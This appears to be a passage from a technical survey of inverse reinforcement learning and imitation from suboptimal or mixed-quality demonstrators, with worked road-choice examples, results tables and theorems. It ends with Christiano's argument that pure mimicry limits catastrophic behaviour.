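where $\bar f_i$ is the average feature total in demonstrator $i$'s recordings and the second term is what the model of that demonstrator predicts. This is the maximum-entropy gradient with each demonstrator weighted by precision. Precision isn't the same as being right, though. Someone who confidently takes the wrong road every time has high precision, and only the bias term can keep their error out of the shared reward.

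Suppose one driver overrates the middling road and perceives the rewards of the good, middling and bad roads as 1, 2 and −1, while another underrates it and perceives them as 1, −2 and −1. With β = ln 2, the first driver takes the roads in the proportions 4:8:1 and earns 0.23 on average, and the second takes them in the proportions 8:1:2 and earns 0.55. The perceived rewards average to 1, 0 and −1, so a learner that maximises the averaged reward takes the good road and earns 1. If both drivers overrated the middling road in the same way, the averages would be 1, 2 and −1, and the learner would take the middling road and earn 0.

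We can't tell from the recordings which case applies, because adding any amount to $w$ and subtracting it from every $b_i$ leaves the predictions unchanged. IRLEED penalises large biases, which pulls the shared reward towards the average of the perceived rewards. This amounts to assuming that the biases roughly cancel. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they can't guarantee recovering the true reward.

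They do prove that ordinary maximum-entropy IRL gets exactly the demonstrators' average return if it treats the pooled recordings as the work of one demonstrator. In experiments, they compared IRLEED with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), a recent IRL algorithm that ignores who made each recording. The tasks were Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and each dataset came from three simulated demonstrators. The table shows returns as a fraction of the best demonstrator's, for experiments in which the demonstrators were biased and the learners could practise in the environment.

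| Task and demonstrators' precision | Average demonstrator | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, low | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Cartpole, high | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Lunar Lander, low | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Lunar Lander, high | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in every row, without any information about which demonstrators were better. IQ also beat the average demonstrator in every row, so, like GAIL in Hopper, it can't have matched the recordings exactly. A ceiling at the best demonstrator describes IQ's results better than one at the average. However, the test favoured IRLEED, because the researchers generated the demonstrators from almost the same model of bias and precision that the algorithm assumes.

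The gains were more modest with less convenient data. In Space Invaders and Q\*bert, the researchers combined games by a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. The human recordings were nearly useless alone because their colours and timing differed from the simulator's. Adding them raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q\*bert, while IQ's scores hardly changed. In the Hopper task, the demonstrators were an expert (which scored 3,457), a partly trained policy (2,121) and a barely trained one (216). IRLEED did better than IQ when learning from all three, but worse than when it learned from the expert alone.

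### Treating each demonstrator as a constraint

Averaging, voting and weighting all need the demonstrators' errors to cancel. Another approach is to assume only a limit on how bad each demonstrator could be, and to keep every reward consistent with those limits. These rewards form a feasible reward set.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study a pool that contains one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some trainees. The designer knows a limit $\xi_i$ on how far each weaker demonstrator falls short. A reward is feasible if it makes the optimal demonstrator's policy $\pi_1$ optimal and satisfies, in every state,

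$$V^{\pi_1}(s) - V^{\pi_i}(s) \le \xi_i$$

When the only demonstrator was a driver who always takes the good road, the margin rule gave the good, middling and bad roads rewards of 1, −1 and −1, so the learner had to guess once the good road closed. Suppose a second driver always takes the middling road and is known to lose at most 1 by it. The good road's reward can then exceed the middling road's by at most 1, which rules out the margin rule's answer. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 are still possible and would send the learner to the bad road, because an upper limit on a driver's losses can't show that a road is bad, only that it isn't too bad.

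Poiani and colleagues find that weaker demonstrators narrow the set of possible rewards most when they act differently from the optimal one yet earn nearly as much. A weaker demonstrator who acts exactly like the optimal one adds no information. Neither does one whose loss is only known to be below $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using weaker demonstrators also requires more data, and the amount can grow sharply when they spread their choices over many actions. Because the pool already includes an optimal demonstrator, the method can't produce a learner that beats the whole pool in the original environment, though it can help a learner adapt to a new one.

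### Removing the optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* allows every member of the pool to be flawed. The paper scales rewards so that they are never negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, and scales occupancy measures to add up to 1 as well. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared bound $\varepsilon_k$ on regret. A reward $r$ is feasible if, for every demonstrator,

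$$\mathrm{Regret}(\rho_k, r) = \max_{\rho}\, r^\top\rho - r^\top\rho_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k$$

The maximum makes this look hard to compute, but the paper turns it into linear constraints. A reward is feasible if and only if there are numbers $v(s)$, one for each state, such that

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \qquad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) - r^\top\rho_k \le \varepsilon_k \qquad \text{for every } k$$

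where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The first line makes $v(s)$ at least as large as the best return available from state $s$. The second keeps each demonstrator within its bound of that best return. Standard software can search such a set efficiently, at least when the number of states is manageable.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of feasible rewards either shrinks or stays the same. It shrinks exactly when some reward in the set would give the new demonstrator more regret than that demonstrator's bound allows. But it never shrinks to a single reward, because a reward that is equal everywhere satisfies any bound. To choose among the remaining rewards, the paper introduces a baseline policy known to be worse than the demonstrators, such as random behaviour, and picks the feasible reward that maximizes the demonstrators' average lead over the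 baseline.

Two new drivers show how a pool can help. On the paper's scale, the true rewards of the good, middling and bad roads become 2/3, 1/3 and 0. One driver takes the good road three days a week and the middling road four, with a regret of 4/21. The other takes the good road three days a week and the bad road four, with a regret of 8/21. Suppose the designer knows both regrets exactly and uses random choice as the baseline.

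| Demonstrators | Learned reward (good, middling, bad) | True return of a learner that maximises it |
|---|---|---|
| First driver only | 0.28, 0.72, 0 | 0 |
| Second driver only | 0.06, 0, 0.94 | −1 |
| Both drivers | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1 |

Each driver alone misleads the learner, because each favours a wrong road, but together they reveal the true reward. The good road is the only one they share, so a learner that averages their behaviour would earn 1 even without the bounds. The bounds also let the learner recover the correct differences in reward between the roads.

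### Two theorems about recovering the right rewards

The paper measures success by the truly best policy's worst regret under any feasible reward, where $\rho^*$ is that policy's occupancy measure. If this regret is zero, every feasible reward makes the policy optimal. Both theorems assume that the declared bounds are correct, so that they exclude no reward the designer hopes to recover.

One theorem applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy:

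$$\mathrm{Gap} \;\le\; \min_{(\rho,\,\varepsilon)} \left\{\|\rho - \rho^*\|_1 + \varepsilon\right\}$$

The minimum is over all mixtures of the demonstrators, and $\varepsilon$ is the average of their regret bounds, weighted as in the mixture. Under any feasible reward, the mixture's regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Replacing the mixture with the best policy changes the return by at most $\|\rho - \rho^*\|_1$, because no reward exceeds 1.

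The other theorem doesn't require any mixture to behave like the best policy. It assumes that the pool can expose every seriously wrong reward. Let $\tilde r$ be any reward that gives the best policy a regret above $\delta$. There must be a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$, under which the best policy is optimal, such that

$$(\tilde r - r')^\top(\rho^* - \rho_k) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon_k - \delta \le \mathrm{Regret}(\rho_k, r') \le \varepsilon_k$$

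The gap is then at most $\delta$. The second condition means that demonstrator $k$ has almost used up its allowance under $r'$. The first means that the best policy's lead over the demonstrator is even larger under $\tilde r$. Adding the best policy's own regret gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\rho_k, \tilde r) = \mathrm{Regret}(\rho^*, \tilde r) + \tilde r^\top(\rho^* - \rho_k) > \delta + (\varepsilon_k - \delta) = \varepsilon_k$$

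so the demonstrator's bound rules $\tilde r$ out.

According to the paper, this theorem needs no near-optimal demonstrator. That is true of the drivers' behaviour, but their declared bounds still limit the result. In a one-off choice of road, we can start with equal rewards and shift reward onto a wrong road until it leads by the smallest declared bound. No driver's regret then exceeds that bound, so the wrong reward remains consistent with the demonstrations. The gap can therefore never be smaller than that bound, however many drivers are added.

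### Where likelihood and rankings can fail

The paper also proves that two other methods can fail badly on data where the first theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small gap. These are maximum-entropy IRL with a fixed precision for each demonstrator, and ranking-based learning in the style of T-REX and D-REX.

For maximum-entropy IRL, the counterexample has two actions. One demonstrator nearly always takes the right action and has a tight bound, while several others always take the wrong one and have loose bounds. The algorithm fits all the recordings at once, so enough bad demonstrators outweigh the good one. If every precision is 1, two bad demonstrators are enough to make the wrong action look better by at least 0.5. Bad demonstrators can't outweigh the good one in the feasible set, because loose constraints can't cancel a tight one. The proof doesn't cover IRLEED, which estimates precisions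 from the data instead of fixing them.

In a road version of the ranking counterexample, one driver always takes the good road, two almost always take the middling road, and one always takes the bad road. The ranking places each of the first three drivers above the fourth but doesn't compare the first driver with the middle two. Fitting these comparisons puts all the reward on the middling road, because two of the three comparisons depend mainly on that road. The example is limited because it includes an optimal demonstrator, and adding the missing comparison would put the good road back on top. It still shows that an incomplete ranking can mislead, which matters when demonstrators have different specialities and nobody can say who is better overall.

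### Shortcuts and calculators

The researchers tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry an agent from one square to another. In the main test, each demonstrator knew a single portal and otherwise took the best route on foot. With all 20 demonstrators, 19 would walk past any given entrance, so a simple vote would reject every shortcut. In an easier test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew them all. The table gives the best policy's regret under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

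| Pool | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Knowledge increases | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Knowledge increases | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The main test is good evidence that demonstrators with separate pieces of knowledge can reveal a reward that none of them optimises. Maximum-entropy IRL gained almost nothing from the extra 19 demonstrators. But the feasible-set method also had a declared bound for each demonstrator and the contrast with a worse baseline, so the comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

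The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score written solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution chained one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers checked how often the trained model scored a perfect solution above one with a single wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, it did so in 70.2% of cases on average, and the rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. The rate for maximum-entropy IRL was 32.3%, worse than guessing. A single demonstrator showed the model only one tool, so the 63.7% figure suggests that some of the success may come from the language model's earlier training.

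Both experiments depend on bounds that a designer may not have. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. The paper suggests tuning unknown bounds by starting loose and tightening them while watching performance on validation data, but judging that performance takes some knowledge of the true reward.

The tests also score the learned reward without training a policy on it, so they can't show a learner beating its demonstrators. A small error in the reward can cause a large loss. Suppose a careful driver takes the good road on nine trips out of ten and the middling road on the other, and three more drivers always take the middling road. With exact bounds and a random baseline, the method gives the good and middling roads rewards of about 0.48 and 0.52. The best policy's regret under this reward is 0.04, about the same as in the portal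 test. But a learner that maximises this reward takes the middling road every time and earns a true return of 0, while the careful driver earns 0.9.

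## Later tests on robots, games and language models

A learned reward can look accurate and still teach a learner the wrong behavior. The most direct tests of whether a learner can outperform the demonstrator therefore train it on the learned reward and compare its return with that of the demonstrations. Several studies since D-REX have done this, and they differ widely in how much information they give the learner beyond the demonstrations.

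### How much worse noise makes a demonstrator

D-REX ranks a clone's attempts by how much noise went into them, but it uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this throws away useful information. Take three attempts with learned totals $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, from least to most noisy. They prove that the D-REX loss pulls the middle total to

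$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}$$

If one of the three attempts had no random actions and another had only random actions, the middle attempt gets the same score whether 1% or 50% of its actions were random.

The theorem identifies a bias in the loss, but its proof assumes that training can set each attempt's total reward freely. A real reward function is more constrained because different attempts pass through the same states, and this can correct much of the bias. On the three roads, for example, with one learned reward per road, the clone's average learned reward at 1% noise must lie exactly 1% of the way from its noise-free average to the random driver's.

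To see how performance really falls, Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. In each one the true return followed an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), whose steepness and position depended on the task. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship that D-REX assumes. Their method, self-supervised reward regression, builds this curve into the reward:

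1. Run adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a first reward and a first policy.
2. Add different amounts of noise to that policy and score the resulting attempts with the first reward.
3. Fit a sigmoid $\sigma(\eta)$ to the scores, where $\eta$ is the noise level.
4. Train a second reward $\hat R$ so that its total along each attempt is close to the curve, by minimising the average of $\left(\sum_t \hat R(s_t,a_t) - \sigma(\eta)\right)^2$.

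The learner then trains on the second reward. Nobody provides rankings, so the only extra information is the assumption that noise lowers performance along such a curve. The demonstrations came from mediocre simulated robots.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
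| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

The new method earned between 2.6 and 3.3 times as much reward as the best demonstration. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the learner on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward. A designer who didn't have the true reward could not make that choice. The choice probably made little difference to reward regression, because its correlations hardly varied between repeats.

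The results only partly support the criticism of D-REX's noise ranking. In Hopper, D-REX's learned reward had almost no correlation with the true reward (−0.02) when D-REX ranked a clone's attempts. The correlation was 0.88 when it ranked attempts by a policy trained with noise from the start, and the new loss raised it only to 0.94. Most of the improvement in Hopper therefore came from having better attempts to compare. The loss mattered in Ant, where it raised the correlation from D-REX's 0.20 to 0.97 on the same attempts.

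Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis. They guided the arm by hand through five weak strokes that narrowly cleared the net. Adversarial IRL alone returned the ball at 107 pixels per second, compared with 123 in the demonstrations. Reward regression reached 162 pixels per second, 32% faster than the demonstrations. The ball's downward acceleration, their measure of spin, rose by 14%, though the abstract gives the increase in topspin as 40%.

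That comparison uses only the robot's successful strokes, which were 75% of the total. If a failed stroke counts as zero speed, the robot's average drops to about 121, level with its human teacher's. The robot hit the ball harder than its teacher but missed more often, so whether it outperformed its teacher depends on the penalty for a miss.

In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) identify two weaknesses of noise. It may barely worsen an attempt if it misses the moments that matter, and it produces only some of the ways a person can do a task badly. When they tried more systematic ways of worsening attempts, the learned rewards tracked the true reward at least as well as before. The second weakness explains why ranking by noise fails with the driver whose signs are switched. Noise makes that driver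 more erratic but never produces a driver with a different habit for comparison.

### Accurate rewards and successful learners

In 2023, Huo, Wang and Xu, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, repaired the same flaw inside D-REX's ranking loss. They start from an error model in which the demonstrator misjudges the value of every action by a random amount and then picks the one that looks best. If the misjudgements follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the result is exactly Boltzmann-rational behaviour. From this model they derive a limit on how far apart two noisy policies can be, and use it to rescale the comparison between an attempt $\tau_i$ and a less noisy attempt $\tau_j$:

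$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\dfrac{\hat R(\tau_j) - \hat R(\tau_i)}{\sqrt{\ln \eta_i - \ln \eta_j}}\right)}$$

Here $\hat R(\tau)$ is the total learned reward over an attempt. The square root is 1.72 for noise levels of 95% and 5%, and 0.83 for 50% and 25%. The gap in total learned reward must therefore be about twice as large for the first pair to give the same confidence.

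Huo and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots and seven Atari games, with unranked demonstrations from partly trained programs. The learner beat the best demonstration in nine of the 12 tasks. Its scores across all 12 averaged 117% more than the average demonstration and 86% more than the best. It also beat D-REX on every task except Q\*bert. These figures are averages over nine trials, unlike the original D-REX scores for Atari, which came from the best training run.

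They then used a better-trained program to produce attempts better than any in the training data, and checked whether the learned rewards could be used to judge them. The table compares those correlations with the learner's return, and includes rewards from maximum-entropy IRL, which they evaluated in the same way.

| Robot | Correlation with true return, maximum entropy | Correlation with true return, weighted ranking | Return from cloning | Return from weighted ranking |
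|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −0.89 | −0.62 | 973 | 2,809 |
| Walker2d | 0.53 | −0.12 | 233 | 1,826 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.37 | 0.90 | 393 | 1,107 |
| Humanoid | −0.63 | 0.96 | 201 | 634 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 0.96 | 697 | 613 |

How well the learned reward extrapolated often did not predict how well the learner performed. In Hopper the reward tended to rank the better attempts in the wrong order, yet the learner nearly tripled the clone's return. This may be because a learner can do well in Hopper with a reward just for staying upright, which may also explain GAIL's high scores there. In Ant the learned reward ranked new attempts almost perfectly, but the learner still did worse than the clone.

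Results on the Ant task suggest that some apparent ceilings come from the reinforcement learning stage rather than the inferred reward. D-REX scored 395 in this study but 2,185 in Chen and colleagues' study, which used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and different demonstrations.

The 2019 experiments left open what would happen if a learner maximised an ordinary IRL reward instead of matching the demonstrations. The maximum-entropy column gives indirect evidence. In three of the five tasks, the maximum-entropy reward tended to score better attempts lower, so dropping the matching objective might not have been enough without something like a ranking to improve the reward. However, Huo and colleagues did not train a learner on those rewards, and in Hopper a learner succeeded despite a negative correlation.

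### Long games with a winner and a loser

A running robot repeats one movement, so a short excerpt shows how well it runs. But an excerpt from a contest may show attack or defence, and a team that was ahead can fall behind. D-REX performs poorly in contests because the way it selects excerpts favours rewards that only grow as the game goes on.

*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such tasks and tests it on capture-the-flag between two teams of two boats. The method compares whole games instead of excerpts. It also requires the final position of a won game to have a higher reward than any opening position, and that of a lost game to have a lower one. As in D-REX, games with less noise are ranked higher, but the method discards every pair in which the noisier game had the better score or result.

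That last step uses a lot of extra information. The score is a team's captures minus its opponents', which decides the game. The designers also programmed a set of manoeuvres in advance, such as "attack" and "guard", and the person demonstrating only chose between them.

The demonstrations were not poor either, since the human side won 47 of 50 games against a computer opponent. To create weaker data, Crowley and colleagues made at least half of a clone's choices subject to noise and removed games that scored above 2. The learned reward then tracked the true score in better games more closely than D-REX's did, and it fell when the opponents captured a flag. But they never trained a learner on this reward. The real boats they raced on the Charles River in Boston used the clone instead, winning one game, losing one and drawing one. The study is evidence that a reward can extrapolate in a contest,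 but it does not test whether a learner can outperform its demonstrator.

### Beating a demonstration on every measure

The methods so far all reduce performance to one number. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) instead compares behavior on each measure separately. It builds on satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people facing hard decisions settle for an acceptable result instead of the best one. If a demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, then anything at least as good on every measure that person cares about should be acceptable too.

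The designer lists the costs $f_k$ that matter, such as a spacecraft's distance from the landing pad and its rate of spin. The learner then tries to minimise a quantity called subdominance, which for an attempt $\tau$ and a demonstration $\tau_D$ is

$$\sum_k \max\left\{0,\ \alpha_k\left(f_k(\tau) - f_k(\tau_D)\right) + 1\right\}$$

The number $\alpha_k$ sets how far the learner must beat the demonstration on cost $k$ before that cost stops adding to the sum. Suppose every $\alpha_k$ is 1 and a demonstration has costs of 3 and 4. A learner with costs of 2 and 3 has a subdominance of 0. If its costs are 2 and 4.5, its subdominance is 1.5, because its advantage on the first cost can't offset its higher second cost. A learner that matches the demonstration exactly has a subdominance of 2, so training pushes it to do better.

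With this objective, a bad demonstration such as a crash stops affecting training once the learner beats it by the required margin on every cost. In feature matching, the crash permanently lowers the target.

The drawback is that the designer must know which quantities matter and that less of each is better, as in Syed and Schapire's game. Sometimes this comes close to supplying the true reward. For HalfCheetah, which should run fast, the designer lists three measures of slowness and one of effort.

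Shah and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations per task from a partly trained program. Their quality varied widely, with returns from 18 to 4,293 in the Walker task. The table gives true returns for the version that practises in the environment. The averages come from demonstrations held out of training, and the best returns from the full set.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Satisficing | T-REX with the same costs | GAIL | Cloning |
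|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 194 | 198 | 199 | 200 | 70 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,470 | 2,657 | 601 | 671 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,591 | 1,535 | 1,595 | 1,283 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 1,688 | 90 | 489 | 526 |

The satisficing learner beat the average demonstration in all four tasks, but it beat the best one only in Cartpole and HalfCheetah, by 2% and 7%. In Walker it earned about 40% of the best demonstration's return. When demonstrations vary this much, a learner can beat the average just by resembling the better ones. Even cloning earned nearly twice the average demonstration's return in HalfCheetah. GAIL had comfortably beaten the best Hopper demonstration in the D-REX experiments but fell below the average one here, so it doesn't seem to beat the best demonstration reliably.

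A demonstrator may care about more than return. T-REX kept Cartpole's pole upright almost perfectly, but it moved the cart far more than the demonstrators did, so it hardly ever matched a demonstration on every cost at once. The satisficing learner matched one on every cost 2.6 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did.

Shah and colleagues also tested their satisficing method on recordings of non-expert people playing Lunar Lander. One version scored 193, above the average human landing but below the best, which scored 303. Cloning, GAIL, adversarial IRL and T-REX all scored below zero. This is one of the few tests on human mistakes, but the result is fragile because the other four versions of the method scored no higher than 6 on the same recordings.

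### Learners that can see the real score

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, report some of the clearest wins over a demonstrator. Their learner sees only the states that the demonstrator passed through and has to work out the actions from its own experience. When it reaches a state similar to one in the recordings, it can learn from what the demonstrator did next. A confidence weight $\Phi$ between 0 and 1 decides how much:

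$$L = \Phi L_{\text{demonstrator}} + (1-\Phi) L_{\text{own}}$$

Both parts of this loss include the reward that the game gives after each action, so the method doesn't infer a reward. A driver who receives 1 for the good road and −1 for the bad one can find the good road without watching anyone.

The demonstrations give the learner a head start. In four of five simplified Atari games, its returns were 24% to 130% higher than those of the same algorithm trained for equally long without demonstrations. In Space Invaders, $\Phi$ rose during the first 1.5 million steps, levelled off, and fell almost to zero by the end of training. The demonstrators in that game averaged 95 points. The learner reached 115 with 15,000 recorded transitions, 170 with 30,000, and 186 with 100,000. More recordings of mediocre play helped because the learner could use the game's own score to correct the mistakes in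 them.

The three comparison methods had no access to that score. One was a form of cloning, and another was a version of GAIL that uses only states. The third learned a reward by contrasting the demonstrator's recordings with unlabelled ones, then trained on that reward. Without the score, none of these methods surpassed the demonstrators in the three games that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis used for this test, although the last two came close.

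### Fine-tuning a language model on human answers

Developers commonly train a language model on questions paired with answers people wrote. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model to make those answers as probable as possible. It is behavioural cloning, with the question as the state and the whole answer as the action. If the writers are right 80% of the time, a model that reproduces their answers perfectly is also right 80% of the time.

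Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, gets more out of the same human answers. In each round the model learns to distinguish them from answers its previous version wrote, and shifts probability towards the human ones. This resembles the contest in GAIL, and as in GAIL, training reaches its optimum when the model's answers have the same distribution as the data. Training can therefore bring a weaker model up to the writers' level, but it doesn't push the model beyond that.

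The alternative is to infer what makes an answer good. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the true reward is one of a large set of possible marking schemes, each of which gives every answer to every question a mark from 0 to 1. They point out that a maths problem may have millions of correct solutions in different words. A learner needs to produce only one answer that is correct under the true scheme, so reproducing one writer's style is harder than necessary.

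They show that maximising likelihood can fail here even if the writer is always right. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. The true scheme accepts 11 of them and a false scheme accepts 10, and the only answer they share is the one the writer always gives. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the accepted answers gives the writer's answer a probability of 1/11 under the true scheme and 1/10 under the false one. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false scheme, however many examples the same writer provides, and the model is right one time in ten.

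Joshi and colleagues' own method keeps a weight for every scheme, starting at 1. When the writer is always right, it works as follows:

1. Give the answer that has the most total weight behind it.
2. Look at the writer's answer, and delete every scheme that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining scheme that rejects the learner's answer.

The learner makes few mistakes even though it never finds out whether its own answers were right. Its answer always has at least as much weight behind it as the writer's, so the weight deleted in step 2 is at least as large as the weight added in step 3, and the total never grows. The true scheme is never deleted, and its weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the starting total. With 1,024 schemes, the learner therefore makes at most 10 mistakes, however many questions it faces.

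For writers who make mistakes, the method changes the weights more gently, and the guarantee becomes relative to the writer. If $D$ is the number of marks by which the writer falls short of the best possible total, $N$ is the number of schemes and $h$ is a step size between 0 and 1, the learner falls short by at most

$$(1+2h)D + \frac{\ln N}{h}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 questions and a million schemes, and the writer loses 2,000 marks. With the best choice of $h$, about 0.06, the learner loses at most about 2,470 marks. The learner therefore scores at least about 75%, compared with the writer's 80%.

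Like Syed and Schapire's guarantee, this sets a lower bound on the learner's performance but no matching upper bound, so the learner may do better than the writer. Whether it does depends on the schemes. Suppose there are only two for the three-road driver. One gives the good, middling and bad roads marks of 1, ½ and 0, and the other reverses those marks. Each time the learner takes the good road, the reversed scheme gains weight relative to the other. With small steps, the learner ends up taking the good road on 5/7 of trips and the bad road on 2/7, for a true return of 3/7. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produced the same mixture and the same ceiling, because there too the set contained a reward and its opposite. If the designer can exclude the reversed scheme, the learner takes the good road from the first trip.

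The work by Joshi and colleagues is purely theoretical. They note that a direct implementation would have to store a weight for every scheme, which is impossible when the schemes are all the settings of a neural network. The tool-use experiment with the small Qwen model inferred a reward from flawed written solutions, but it didn't train a model to write better ones.

### When the demonstrations get worse

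A poor demonstrator leaves more room for improvement. HalfCheetah allows a rough comparison between two studies. In the original D-REX experiment, the demonstration scored 188 and the learner scored 973, about five times as much. When Chen and colleagues gave D-REX a demonstration that scored 1,085, the learner scored 1,619, only about one and a half times as much. The better demonstration led to a better learner but a smaller gain. The studies differ in other ways, including the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the exact ratios mean little.

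Huo and colleagues offer a theorem to the same effect. It guarantees that the learner will beat the average demonstration if the demonstrator falls far enough short of the optimum. The required shortfall is a measure of the learner's remaining error multiplied by

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, ignoring sign. At γ = 0.99 this is about 28,000 times the largest reward, while no demonstrator can fall short by more than 200 times the largest reward. The theorem therefore applies only when the learner is already almost perfect. They acknowledge that they haven't studied how poor demonstrations must be before their method has an advantage over standard ones.

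Shah and colleagues varied demonstration quality by sorting the demonstrations by true return and removing the best or worst 10% to 40%. In Cartpole, both T-REX and the satisficing learner kept beating the best remaining demonstration as quality fell. In most of the other tasks, the satisficing learner was more robust to falling quality than T-REX and adversarial IRL, as expected, since its objective ignores demonstrations the learner has already beaten. T-REX did exceptionally well in HalfCheetah.

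The gains should disappear when behaviour is so poor that adding noise can't make it noticeably worse, because the amount of noise then no longer shows which behaviour is better. The capture-the-flag study unintentionally came close to this point. Crowley and colleagues cloned the same 50 games twice, once from the person's choices of manoeuvre and once from the boats' basic steering commands. The first clone won 99 of 100 games, while the second won two and lost by an average of 1.86 captures. The demonstration games had been played only to two captures. Random steering could hardly have done worse than the second clone, so a ranking made by adding noise to it would have contained almost no information, even though the demonstrator had won nearly every game.

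## Whether the ceiling is a defect or a protection

A learner that stops at the demonstrator's level is of little use to someone who can't do the task well. Brown and colleagues point out that people may be good at a task but struggle to demonstrate it by guiding a robot's arm or steering it remotely. Others lack the precision or timing, or have a physical impairment. Someone whose hands shake knows that a cup of tea should stay level, but a robot that matched their demonstration would spill the tea, even though it could keep the cup level.

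Christiano sees an advantage in a learner that only copies. In *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital, he writes that such a learner "never does anything you wouldn't do". This rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. For example, a learner that copies someone who wouldn't plot to seize power won't plot to seize power either.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gives some of this protection even when the learned reward is badly wrong. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes its reward functions as classifiers that separate the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and these need not describe what anyone wants. In one run on the three roads, the learned weight was −1, which favours the bad road. A learner that maximised that reward would earn −1, but the algorithm still earned 3/7 because matching limits the learner's return from below as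 well as from above.

How much protection copying gives depends on what the learner matches. Suppose a driver always takes the middling road, and the only feature is the road-quality score. A learner that takes the good road half the time and the bad road half the time has the same feature expectation, 0, though the driver never takes either road. To be sure it never does what the driver wouldn't do, the learner has to match the driver's occupancy measure.

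### When the learner can't copy the demonstrator

Christiano still considers plain copying seriously flawed, because people and machines have different abilities. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person never stacks the blocks slowly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, is 0.59 for a robot that always fails and 0.66 for one that stacks slowly on 95% of attempts and fails on the rest.

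Christiano's video-game example shows the same problem in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. A person sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may then distinguish the person from the learner by the star alone. A learner that trains to collect stars could end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score by playing differently.

His remedy, which Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* sets out in full, is for the demonstrator to adapt to the learner:

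1. The person and the learner each attempt the task.
2. A classifier tries to tell which attempt is the person's.
3. The learner adjusts its behaviour to look more like the person's.
4. The person adjusts theirs to look more like the learner's, but must still complete the task.

They repeat this until one of them can't make any more progress. In the video game, the person would notice that the classifier relies on stars and stop collecting them. In the block task, the person would stack slowly. The robot could then copy the person and succeed as often as the person does.

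The learner can acquire only what Christiano calls the intersection of its abilities and the person's, which can be less than either has alone. If the person can move only by walking and the learner only by crawling, the learner can't acquire any way of moving. This limit can also protect against catastrophe, because only the person chooses actions for their consequences. The learner tries only to be indistinguishable from the person, and a catastrophic action would reveal the difference. This argument requires a classifier that can recognise both success and catastrophe, and a person who understands the classifier well enough to adapt to it.

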